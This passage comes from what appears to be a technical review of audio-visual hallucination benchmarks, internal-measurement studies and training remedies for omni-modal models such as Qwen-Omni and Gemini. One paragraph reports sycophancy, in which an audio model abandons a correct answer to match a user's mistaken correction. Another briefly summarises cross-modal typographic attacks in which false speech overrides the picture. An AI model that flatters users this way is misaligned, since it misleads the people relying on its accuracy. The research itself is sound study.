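(The paper's precision figures imply somewhat different values for Gemini on events, by about four points, and for VideoLLaMA2 on objects and events, by up to eight.)

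Qwen3-Omni accepted about 90% of the swapped narrations as descriptions of the scene. The older Qwen2.5-Omni did much better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only about 10%. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely mentioned the mismatch in THUD's swapped clips, where the prompt didn't ask about one. The clips differ, but the contrast suggests that Gemini can detect many mismatches that it doesn't mention unless asked.

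Four of the six models, including Gemini, were worse at rejecting false events than false objects. Gemini answered "yes" for about a third of the false events.

### Scores on the temporal tasks

The next table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Same time | Order | Current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.1 | 30.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.3 | 31.5 | 53.1 |
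| video-SALMONN 2 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50.0 | 32.3 | 45.7 |
| video-SALMONN | 50.0 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

No open model did better than guessing on the same-time and order tasks. Qwen3-Omni classified the event as happening while the person spoke in every clip where this was true and in nearly every clip where it wasn't. It had similarly labelled almost all of THUD's shifted clips as synchronised.

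The open models did better at choosing the current action, where they could partly rely on the picture. Gemini was clearly ahead on the same-time task, but its 53.9% on the order task is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues take Gemini's results as a sign that their questions are valid. This is convincing for the scene task, but they report no human scores, so some of the order questions may be unclear.

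### Can the models follow each stream alone?

A model that couldn't make out the words would fail these tests even if it never confused the sound with the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked Qwen3-Omni what the person in each clip says. Its word error rate was about 9%, measured against transcripts from a specialised speech recogniser. They also asked when the speech starts and stops, and its answers overlapped with a speech detector's by 0.88 on average. They conclude that the model handles each stream well on its own but can't reliably combine them.

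They also removed one stream at a time or added a transcript of the speech to the prompt. The table shows Qwen3-Omni's accuracy in percent.

| Input | Scene | Object | Event | Same time | Order | Current action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and speech | 55.1 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 | 61.8 |
| Both, plus a transcript | 53.3 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 33.2 | 49.7 |
| Picture only | 49.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 50.3 | 33.2 | 47.2 |
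| Speech only | 50.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 50.4 | 24.5 | 50.5 |

Removing the cook's speech cut the model's errors by about a quarter on objects and by half on events. This is good evidence of audio-driven video hallucination, because the questions are about what is visible.

On events, the model also did better with only the speech than with both streams. (The paper's text reports a drop in accuracy here, but its table shows a six-point rise.) The model can't see events without the picture, so many of these questions must be answerable from the speech alone. The speaker usually mentions the real events, while the mixed events match neither stream. With both streams, the model gets the patties and the paper towel and apparently combines them.

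Giving the model a transcript hardly changed its scene and same-time scores, so mishearing doesn't explain those failures. But the transcript made the model much worse at naming the current action, perhaps because the misleading words were now in writing as well.

The conclusion about separate streams is better supported for speech than for the picture. Qwen3-Omni recognises most visible objects, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it can identify when a visible action starts and stops. So some of its temporal errors may come from misjudging when things happen on screen.

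### False explanations in C³PO

The speakers in SVHalluc mostly say true things, but about another moment or another video. *C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a speaker is wrong about the event on screen. In one video, a person rides a board down a sandy slope and flips forward when the board's nose digs into the sand. A voice says that the front of the board snapped off. Asked what caused the flip, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "front of the board snaps off", although the board is visibly intact.

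The benchmark has about 3,400 items and uses 25 templates. Some templates require a model to combine information from several inputs, and others contain a contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, the answers and the material to add, based on real videos, pictures or recordings. Other programs then produced the voices and images. The questions are at most 12 words long and must not mention the audio, the video or a discrepancy. Models answer in their own words, and Qwen3-Omni judges whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

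Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2% overall and Qwen3-Omni scored 44.0%, while people scored 88.6% on a sample of 250 items. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have an advantage because a Gemini model wrote the items. The people also had an advantage because they were told that some items contain conflicting information.

In a separate analysis of ten smaller open models, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86% to 95% of the failures to dominance, in which the model relied on one input and ignored the rest. In the remaining failures, the model used several inputs but combined them incompletely. Gemini 3.1 Pro made an error that fits neither category on another video, in which a man loses his grip while lifting a television and a voice says that he tripped over a toolbox. The model rejected the toolbox explanation but said that he had let go to swat an insect, which neither the picture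 nor the voice suggested.

### The easiest and the hardest conflict

The ten models were right 61.6% of the time on one kind of conflict and 5.5% of the time on another. (Elsewhere the paper gives 92% and 33%, perhaps for a different group of models, but the order is the same.)

In the easiest kind of item, the speaker says that something on screen should not be taken literally, for example that a ruler is "illustrative only", and the item includes a still image. In the hardest kind, a confident voice gives the wrong cause for a visible event, as with the board. Nothing marks the statement as false, and there is no still image. The model has to work out the cause from the video and then reject the spoken explanation.

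Mukherjee and colleagues explain the gap partly by the disclaimer and partly by the image. When the video and the voice disagree, a model with only those two inputs has to pick one, but a still image can agree with one of them and break the tie. Accuracy on conflicts, in percent, seems to support this at first:

| Model | Video and sound | Video, sound and image | Video, sound and image: compliance reports |
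|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.3 | 50.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.7 | 77.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 12.0 | 66.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.5 | 62.0 | 29.5 |

Of the 15 models tested, all but PandaGPT did better on the conflicts in the middle column than on those with only video and sound. The conflicts in the last column also come with a still image, but Qwen3-Omni scored 62 points lower on them than on those in the middle column. An image helps only if it bears on the disputed fact. In one example, a voice says that basil paste has been stored safely, while the video shows a man opening a fridge to take something out. The image is a sign requiring food to be covered, which gives no evidence about what the man did.

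The middle column covers only two templates and the last column only one, so the differences may be due more to the tasks than to the number of inputs. Testing models on the same conflict with and without the image would show how much the image contributes.

### Which stream wins depends on the task

Mukherjee and colleagues also report which input dominated in several kinds of conflict, as percentages averaged over the open models. The percentages don't add up to 100, probably because they are shares of all answers, including the correct ones.

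| Conflict | Sound dominated | Image dominated | Text or prior expectation dominated | Incomplete combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voice gives a false cause | 18 | 4 | 67 | 6 |
| The sound doesn't suit the scene | 52 | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| The voice gives a false quantity | 41 | 8 | 31 | 9 |
| The speaker disclaims what is shown | 23 | 7 | 12 | 8 |

The same models fail mostly by following the sound in one row of the table and mostly by following text or expectation in another, so no fixed ranking of the streams can describe them.

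The category "text" is hard to interpret for speech. The written question about the board doesn't mention a snapped board, so that idea must have come from the voice or from the model's own expectations. Mukherjee and colleagues report that when the narration gives a false cause, models typically accept it without checking it against the video. Many of the answers in the 67% may therefore have followed the speaker's words, in which case the 18% understates the voice's influence.

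Simple visual dominance doesn't fit these results. A model that always relied on the picture would do well on false causes if it could work out the cause from the video, but the ten models were almost always wrong. On MMA-Bench, by contrast, several models seemed to rely on the picture even when asked about the sound. One likely reason for the difference is that models recognize words much better than other sounds. Qwen3-Omni transcribed most of SVHalluc's speech correctly, but it often failed to name MMA-Bench's sounds even without a misleading picture.

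The low image figures are weaker evidence. In conflicts where the picture is right, an answer that follows it counts as correct, so visual dominance can't be scored as a failure.

### Misled by the sound, or deferring to the speaker?

If a model attributes the accident to a snapped board, the speech may have caused it to misinterpret the picture. Alternatively, the model may have detected that the board was intact but based its answer on the speech anyway. That would be deference, which is still an error here but a different one from hallucination. Deferring to the speaker is often sensible, since a commentator may have had a better view of the accident, and the question about the board doesn't specify which source to trust.

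Deference to the speaker could also explain part of the gap between the easiest and the hardest conflict. A model that always trusted the voice would be right in the easiest, where the speaker says that a ruler is only illustrative, and wrong in the hardest, where the speaker blames a snapped board. Mukherjee and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that models that make little use of sound do well on the easiest conflict because the visual evidence settles it. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct.

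Models do sometimes defer in this way. *Hearing is Believing? (2026)* tests audio models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a model answers correctly, then changes its answer to match the user's mistaken correction, although its reasoning stays largely intact. The false claim comes from the user, as in *Senses Wide Shut*, not from a voice in the recording.

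Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, found that false speech can override the picture. This happened far more often when the speech stated an answer than when it named an object. They do not establish how much of the effect is due to perception, to combining sound and picture, or to following instructions.

Deference is a weaker explanation for the errors on SVHalluc, because its object and event questions ask directly what is visible. The basil question also asks whether the footage supports the report, so a model that relies on the report alone hasn't done what the user asked. Deference is harder to rule out for the questions about causes. Mukherjee and colleagues also report no scores for the same videos without the false explanation, so some models may have been unable to work out the cause even without it.

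*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that could fill this gap. It tests claims written on the screen by showing each video without a claim, with an accurate claim and with a claim that gets one fact wrong. If the claims were spoken instead, the version without a claim would show whether a model can find the cause from the picture. A follow-up question about the state of the board could then help separate the two explanations. A model that answers that the board is intact but still gives a snapped board as the cause has probably deferred to the speaker, while one that reports seeing a broken board has hallucinated.

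## Measurements inside the models

When a model leaves the ambulance siren out of its description of the street, it may not have detected the siren, or it may have detected it and written about the silent car anyway. Researchers can't tell which happened from the description alone. With open models, they can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and several studies from 2026 searched these for signs of the missing sounds.

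A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which several of these studies use, has 36 of them, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer updates every token's vector, called its hidden state, partly by adding information from the token itself and those before it, a step known as attention:

$$\text{information added at token } i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

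Here $v_j$ is the information available from token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which add up to 1, determine how much of it token $i$ receives. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities.

A siren on the soundtrack can affect the description only if attention carries information from the audio tokens to the words the model is writing, either directly or through other tokens, such as those of the question.

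### Descriptions of 500 clips

Selvakumar and colleagues took 250 ordinary clips from AudioCaps and made another 250 by swapping soundtracks. They wanted sounds that nobody could guess from the picture, so they paired sounds and pictures whose captions had the least in common. In one swapped clip, a black bird sits on a wire while a man talks over the sound of running water. The researchers worked mainly with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and asked it to "describe what you see and hear".

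Another language model compared each description with people's captions of the soundtrack and gave it a score from 0 to 1. It ignored remarks about the picture but took off points for sounds that were missing or invented. In an example from its instructions, a description earns 0.25 when it mentions drilling but leaves out music and a man's voice, and adds birdsong, rustling and a sigh. On a sample of 200 descriptions, the scores agreed well with those of two human raters (a correlation of 0.82).

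Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% on the matched clips and 23% on the swapped ones. Selvakumar and colleagues had considered using AVHBench but found that its pictures misled models too little. On AVHBench's questions about whether a visible object makes a sound, accuracy was 75.6% with the picture and 73.0% without it.

### Where the attention goes

The simplest internal measurement averages the attention weights from the words of a description to each kind of input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio tokens received 40% to 50% of the attention in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that. Attention to the picture grew in the middle layers and reached 20% to 40% in layers 15 to 30. The prompt text received most of the rest.

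*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, the paper that introduced MMA-Bench, has a similar analysis of 100 clips. Text received 81% of all attention in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and 56% in VideoLLaMA2. The researchers then set the text aside and measured how the remaining attention changed when the question was about the sound instead of the picture. Their measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread $s$ of the values:

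$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{picture question}} - \mu_{\text{sound question}}}{s}$$

For Qwen2.5-Omni, $d$ was positive for picture tokens and negative for audio tokens, so the model shifted attention towards whichever stream the question was about. The shift was larger on swapped clips and peaked around layer 17 for picture tokens and layer 22 for audio tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni therefore treats the two questions differently, and the researchers think it scores poorly on swapped sound because the shift is too weak. The shift grew when they retrained the model on mismatched clips. VideoLLaMA2's shift was about the same on matched and swapped clips.

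However, attention weights can be misleading. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) examined the same small Qwen2.5-Omni as Selvakumar and colleagues and found that attention to the picture jumps at layer 31. Most of the jump goes to a few tokens, usually the first patch of a frame, whose vectors are abnormally large. Such tokens, known as attention sinks, attract attention without supplying useful content. When the researchers prevented all text tokens from attending to the sound or the picture in layers 31 to 35, accuracy on a multiple-choice test about speakers in videos went from 42.2% to 42.5%.

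The rise that Selvakumar and colleagues found starts around layer 15, so attention sinks at layer 31 can't explain all of it. But a high attention weight doesn't prove that a token contributed anything. The model could also still have information about the sound when attention to it is low, because other tokens could have picked up that information in the early layers, where attention to the sound was high.

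### Reading words from the audio tokens

To find out what the audio tokens contain, Selvakumar and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. A model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer, to choose the next word. The researchers applied it to the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ of every audio token $i$ in every layer $\ell$ and noted the vocabulary entry with the highest score:

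$$\text{word}(i, \ell) = \arg\max_w \left( W_U h_i^{\ell} \right)_w$$

Many of the results were recognisable names of sounds or their sources, such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", sometimes in Chinese. Words for actions, such as "neighing", appeared less consistently, and descriptions such as "rock music" were rare.

The researchers then had the language-model judge check whether these words covered the sounds in the human captions. The words scored 61.4%, compared with 23% for the written descriptions of swapped clips. Two other models had a similar gap on swapped clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% on the internal words and 22.1% on its descriptions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

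The two scores in each pair measure different things. The internal score measures recall, the share of true sounds that appear among the words, with no deduction for wrong ones. The score for descriptions is also lowered by invented sounds. If the soundtrack contains only a siren and the audio tokens yield "siren", "engine", "dog" and "music", recall is 100%, but a description that listed all four sounds would score far lower. A fair comparison would also measure the recall of the descriptions and check how often the internal words match the captions of unrelated clips by chance.

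The result is still good evidence that the model registers many sounds. The picture in a swapped clip gives no clue to the true sound, so a word such as "drill" must have come from the soundtrack. Selvakumar and colleagues also found the right words inside the model when its description left out the sound.

The result doesn't establish that the model could have used those words. They became readable mainly in the last five layers of this model (31 to 35), where Suharitdamrong and colleagues could cut off both streams without any loss of accuracy. The same information may well be present earlier in a form that the output matrix can't turn into words, but the logit lens wouldn't detect it.

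### Blocking one stream

Selvakumar and colleagues tested more directly whether the picture interferes with the sound. They used attention knockout, which blocks the generated words from attending to one stream's tokens by setting those attention weights to zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. If blocking a stream changes the description, the generated words depended on that stream in those layers. The prompt was now either "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear". The table gives the approximate changes in score relative to the unblocked model.

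| Clips | Prompt | Sound blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | What you see | No real change | 10% worse |
| Matched | What you hear | 10% worse | 10% worse |
| Swapped | What you see | No real change | Up to 40% worse |
| Swapped | What you hear | Up to 50% worse | Up to 50% better |

On matched clips, blocking the sound barely affected descriptions of the sound, because the model could infer most of it from the picture. On swapped clips, blocking the picture in the last layers considerably improved descriptions of the sound. The earlier layers had mixed the two streams as usual, so information about the sound must have survived until the last layers. This is the best evidence in the study that information from the picture overrides sound information the model has already encoded.

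The size of the recovery is less certain. Selvakumar and colleagues write that the score approached the level for matched clips, but a 50% improvement from 23% would bring it only to about 35%, well short of the matched level of 60%. The starting score may have been different, though, because the prompt was different. Part of the improvement may also come from the model inventing fewer sounds, such as the helicopter's noise, when it can't use the picture. The score would then rise even if the model mentioned no more of the true sounds than before.

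VideoLLaMA 2.1 improved even more when the researchers blocked the picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less, and it also did better on matched clips with the picture blocked.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also used knockout, but found no direct path from the picture or sound to the answer. The picture and sound streams first exchanged information. Both then passed information to the question tokens in the middle layers, and the answer drew on the question in the late layers. The different tasks may explain the conflict with Selvakumar and colleagues. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, and the options specify in advance what the model should look for. A description has dozens of words, and the model may need to draw on the clip again for each one. A nine-layer block near the top of the model also reaches below layer 31, where Suharitdamrong and colleagues' cut began.

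### Tracing each word to a stream

Blocking or removing a stream has a drawback, which is that the model may compensate by relying more on the other one. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, introduced a method called MALT that avoids this by leaving the model as it is. It takes the logit of a word that the model has written and traces it back through the layers, splitting it into contributions from the tokens that attention drew on:

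$$\text{logit} = C_{\text{video}} + C_{\text{audio}} + C_{\text{prompt}} + C_{\text{earlier words}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

The last term combines several parts that don't belong to any stream, such as constants built into the model. In one example, a man is on screen while a baby cries out of view. The word "man" gets more of its logit from the video, and "baby" gets more from the audio.

Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to nine open models and 300 videos. They sorted the relevant words into names of sources, such as "ambulance", and words for the sound itself, such as "siren". The video contributed more than the audio to both kinds of word in every model, but the audio's share was larger for sound words than for source words. In the small Qwen2.5-Omni, the video supplied 41% of the logit for source words and the audio supplied 5%. For sound words, the video supplied 26% and the audio 9%.

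They also made 50 swapped clips and asked the models for a one-sentence caption of the scene and its sounds. The next table shows how many captions mentioned the event in the picture, the event on the soundtrack, or both. The last two columns show the average contributions to words about the event on the soundtrack. Each model has its own scale, so these averages can be compared only within a model.

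| Model | Seen event only | Heard event only | Both | Neither | Heard words: from video | Heard words: from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 19 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 0.00 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 21 | 3 | 23 | 3 | 0.09 | 5.04 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 14 | 3 | 27 | 4 | −0.17 | 5.94 |
| Ola-7B | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 | −0.04 | 4.46 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 28 | 5 | 11 | 6 | −0.49 | 7.65 |
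| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 10.40 | 16.94 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 13 | too few words | too few words |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39 | 0 | 2 | 9 | too few words | too few words |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 0 | 3 | 8 | too few words | too few words |

(Ola-7B could process only 46 of the clips and Audio-Visual Flamingo 48.)

When a model mentions the sound, it mostly draws on the audio. The models differ far more in how often they mention the sound. A caption that mentions only the seen event omits the heard one, but it isn't necessarily a hallucination. MiniCPM-o 2.6 mentioned the heard event in 2 of the 50 captions, although Selvakumar and colleagues could identify about three quarters of the true sounds from its audio tokens. The two results come from different clips, but together they suggest that this model registers many sounds that it never reports.

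To study compensation, Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence and had the model score the same caption again. For names of sources in the small Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio's contribution fell by 0.66 on average and the video's rose by 0.69, so the logit hardly changed. A researcher who compared only the scores with and without sound would have concluded that the sound contributed nothing, which is a reason for caution about the earlier experiments in which researchers removed a stream. In both versions of MiniCPM-o, silence raised the average logit, so for these models a silent soundtrack isn't a neutral way of removing the sound.

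MALT credits a contribution to the token that attention took it from, but that token may have picked up the information elsewhere. For example, an audio token can contain information from a nearby video frame. MALT also cannot explain why a model left something out, because it traces only words that the model wrote.

### False details in questions about films

*Senses Wide Shut* also tests whether models register a conflict, in this case between the written question and the picture or sound. Its benchmark, IMAVB, uses 500 unedited film clips of one to five minutes, with four questions about each. Two are about the picture and two about the sound, and one question in each pair contains a false detail.

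In one clip, a man in a suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The visual question asks what colour a woman's dress is when the two men face each other, and in the false version the shirt is blue. The audio question asks what the man says as "a delicate string melody swells", and in the false version the melody is a loud drumbeat. Every question has four ordinary options, plus one for rejecting a visual detail and one for rejecting an audio detail. The researchers watched all the clips and checked all 2,000 questions by hand.

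The table gives the percentage of right answers for some of the nine models. For questions with a false detail, only the rejection that matches that detail counts as right.

| Model | True detail: picture | True detail: sound | False detail: picture | False detail: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| OLA | 71.0 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
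| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Most models almost never rejected a false detail, especially about the sound. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more false details but also did worse on questions that contained none. Changing the prompt mostly changed how often a model objected, whether or not the description was true. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni whether a description of the sound was true or false, it accepted 99.0% of the true descriptions and rejected 2.0% of the false ones. When they also asked for an explanation, it accepted 46.0% of the true descriptions and rejected 63.2% of the false ones. The two percentages add up to 101.0 for the first prompt and 109.2 for the second, compared with 100 for guessing.

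The researchers then looked for signs of the conflict inside the eight open models. They took the hidden state $h$ of the last input token and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from it the probability that the question contained a false detail:

$$P(\text{false} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns. They tested each probe on clips it hadn't seen in training. For every model except Baichuan-Omni, the best layer gave an accuracy of 76.5% to 86.0% for the picture and 64.9% to 78.8% for the sound.

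However, a probe may succeed without any information from the clip, because the wording of false details can be slightly odd. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 73.4% accuracy for the picture and 71.4% for the sound. The researchers therefore removed from the hidden states everything they could predict from the text and retrained the probes. The probes then reached 76.7% to 80.7% for the picture, above the text-only classifier, but 65.0% to 69.5% for the sound, below it.

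The audio result is even weaker than this comparison suggests. The probes had two true questions for every false one, so always answering "true" would score 66.7% unless the researchers weighted the results to correct for the imbalance. The claim that models detect a false detail but fail to act on it is therefore well supported for the picture but not for the sound. Baichuan-Omni's probes reached 98.7% or more, peaking as early as layer 2. They probably picked up something other than the conflict, and the researchers leave this model out of some comparisons.

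For visual details, there is a clear gap between the models' hidden states and their answers. After the correction for text, the probes did about equally well on OLA (79.0%) and Qwen3-Omni (79.8%), but OLA rejected 6.8% of the false visual details and Qwen3-Omni rejected 72.8%. A trace of the conflict does appear in the output. In the seven models that rarely reject, the right rejection was the second choice for 23.0% of questions with a false detail, compared with 15.2% of the matching questions with a true detail.

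*Senses Wide Shut* also describes a correction that feeds the probe's estimate back into the answer. If $g$ is the estimated probability of a false detail and $\Delta$ is the lead of the best ordinary option over the best rejection, the new logit of a rejection option is roughly

$$L' = L + \sigma\big(\gamma(g - t)\big)\,(s\Delta + \delta)$$

where $\gamma$, $t$, $s$ and $\delta$ are settings that the researchers tuned for each model. The more confident the probe is, the more of the lead the rejection options make up. On average across the eight models, the share of false details rejected rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on questions without one fell from about 65% to 52%. The average of these two measures improved by 15.0 points, or by 9.9 when the researchers allowed a loss of no more than 3 points on ordinary questions.

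The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the hidden states contain usable information about the conflict. This interpretation would be more convincing if they had also tested the correction using the text-only classifier. That classifier also detects false details fairly well, so it might produce much of the gain without using the clip. The researchers acknowledge that for seven of the models the correction makes rejection more likely rather than improving perception.

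Other studies used probes to find where in a model its preference for one input forms. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) places this in the middle to late layers. In *Tri-PvP* (2026), the probes for Qwen2.5 were nearly as accurate after the first few layers as at the end, while those for Gemma 4 improved until the middle to late layers. A preference for the sound was harder to detect than one for the picture or text. The depth appears to vary between models, so a remedy that targets particular layers in one model may not work in another.

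### Is visual dominance inherited?

Some developers build an omni-modal model by adding an audio encoder to an existing vision-language model, which has never been trained on sound. Others train on large datasets made for vision-language models. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that this history causes visual dominance. To test this, they prompted Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the audio. At each word, they gave the same picture and preceding words to the vision-only Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its base model. They then recorded where the word Qwen2.5-Omni produced ranked among Qwen2.5-VL's predictions.

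Of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds, 66% were the first choice of Qwen2.5-VL, which had no access to the soundtrack, and another 19% were Qwen2.5-VL's second or third choice. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct", and those words matched Qwen2.5-VL's first choices. It also mentioned a child speaking, but the two models' choices differed there.

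InternOmni is a cleaner test because its developers started from the trained weights of InternVL, a vision-language model. About 90% of InternOmni's audio words were among InternVL's top three.

These figures suggest that the soundtrack had little influence on most of the words, but they overstate this. In half of the clips the sound matched the picture, so even a model that made good use of the soundtrack would write words that the picture makes likely. The preceding words also make the next one easier to predict. After "I hear the sound of a", a model that sees a helicopter can predict the next word even if it is unrelated to Qwen2.5-Omni. Selvakumar and colleagues could have checked this by repeating the comparison with an unrelated vision-language model. If that model predicted the words equally well, the similarity would come from the shared picture and text, not from inheritance.

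The alternative is that something in the architecture favours the picture, possibly the number of tokens, since video usually takes up many more positions than audio. In eight of the nine models that Cascone and colleagues studied, the average audio token contributed more than the average video token, and video contributed more in total because it had more tokens. The exception is VideoLLaMA2.1, which samples only eight frames. The published averages imply that it has roughly twice as many audio tokens as video tokens, yet video still contributed nearly three times as much as audio to the names of sources, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

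A direct test would be to train several models with the same architecture but different training histories. One could start from a vision-language model, another from an audio-language model, and a third could learn both streams together from balanced data. If the dominant stream changed with the starting point, training would be the cause. If the picture dominated in all three, the architecture would be the more likely cause. Selvakumar and colleagues compared finished models that differ in both architecture and training, so they write only that the bias could "potentially" come from training.

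Ma and Lin swapped the image or the audio and measured how much the probabilities of the answers to questions about sound changed. In both model families they tested, the image mattered about as much as the audio, before and after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training on deliberately mismatched examples reduced the image's share of the effect by 59.9% without changing the architecture, so the architecture doesn't force a model to depend this heavily on the image. This doesn't prove that earlier vision-language training caused the dependence, because new training might also compensate for an architectural handicap.

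## Training on mismatched clips

Models may hallucinate sounds because the sound and picture in their training data almost always match. If so, training them on mismatched clips should reduce these hallucinations. Several groups have tried this, mostly in 2026. They present their methods as remedies, but their experiments also test this explanation.

A model may score better after training on mismatched clips because it now bases its answers about sound on the soundtrack. Alternatively, it may have become more likely to deny sounds or report edits whatever the clip contains. Control clips and questions about sounds that are present help to distinguish these explanations, because a model with this bias will get more of them wrong.

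### An early attempt with Video-LLaMA

Kim and colleagues introduced AVHBench in 2024 and also retrained Video-LLaMA, the model that had never trained on audio and answered yes to almost everything. For audio alignment, they trained the adapter between the audio encoder and the language model on recordings with written descriptions. They also fine-tuned the language model on 87,624 questions about 10,327 videos, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. These questions came from the same automatic steps as the benchmark's, but nobody checked them, so many of the answers were probably wrong.

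The table shows accuracy in percent. AVinstruct is a separate set of multiple-choice questions about sound and picture.

| Training | Visible? | Making sound? | Matching | AVinstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| Audio alignment | 52.8 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.1 | 76.6 | 50.8 | 44.2 |
| Both | 83.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain on the hallucination questions but made almost no difference on AVinstruct, where audio alignment helped much more. The fine-tuning videos came from the same collections as the test videos, so some of the gain on AVHBench may reflect familiarity with its questions. The picture still interfered a little. The fully retrained model scored 81.1% on the sound questions with the soundtrack alone, about four points more than with sound and picture together. Its accuracy remained close to chance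 when it had to decide whether a soundtrack belonged to a video.

### How preference training works

Fine-tuning shows a model only the answer it should give. Preference training also shows it an answer to avoid. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

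Here $c$ is the clip and the prompt, $y^+$ is the better answer, and $y^-$ is the worse one. The model in training is $p_\theta$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change.

One of Wen and colleagues' training pairs uses an animated music video with its sound muted. The better answer is that the soundtrack is silent throughout, while the worse one describes female vocals, an electronic rock beat, rain and thunder. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training makes the better answer 20 times as likely and the worse one 20 times less likely, the bracket is about $3 - (-3) = 6$ and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.6)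 \approx 0.44$.

A model that reported silence for every video would do just as well on this pair, so the training set also needs clips with sound, for which reporting silence is the worse answer.

### Teaching Qwen3-Omni to judge timing

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on data from their edited clips, then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs drawn from edited and ordinary videos. The pairs about timing use each video both in sync and with its sound shifted. "Synchronised" is the better answer for the in-sync version and the worse answer for the shifted one, so the training doesn't reward giving the same answer every time.

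The next table compares the original model, a version with fine-tuning only, and the final model. The last four tests measure general understanding of video. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuning only | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUD, timing | 34.3 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| VGGSoundSync, timing | 36.8 | 46.7 | 56.4 |
| Video-MME | 69.2 | 43.8 | 70.1 |
| LVBench | 49.1 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
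| WorldSense | 50.3 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Daily-Omni | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that preference training protected the model's general abilities. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the final model started from a version fine-tuned on synchronisation data alone, not from the version in the middle column. They report only the THUD score for that starting version, which may never have lost its general abilities. Its score was already 73.9%, so most of the improvement in timing came before preference training.

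The kind of preference pair also mattered less than the paper suggests. The THUD score was 82.2% with pairs built from the fine-tuned model's own mistakes, plus descriptions of ordinary videos, and 81.2% when the in-sync and shifted pairs replaced the model's mistakes.

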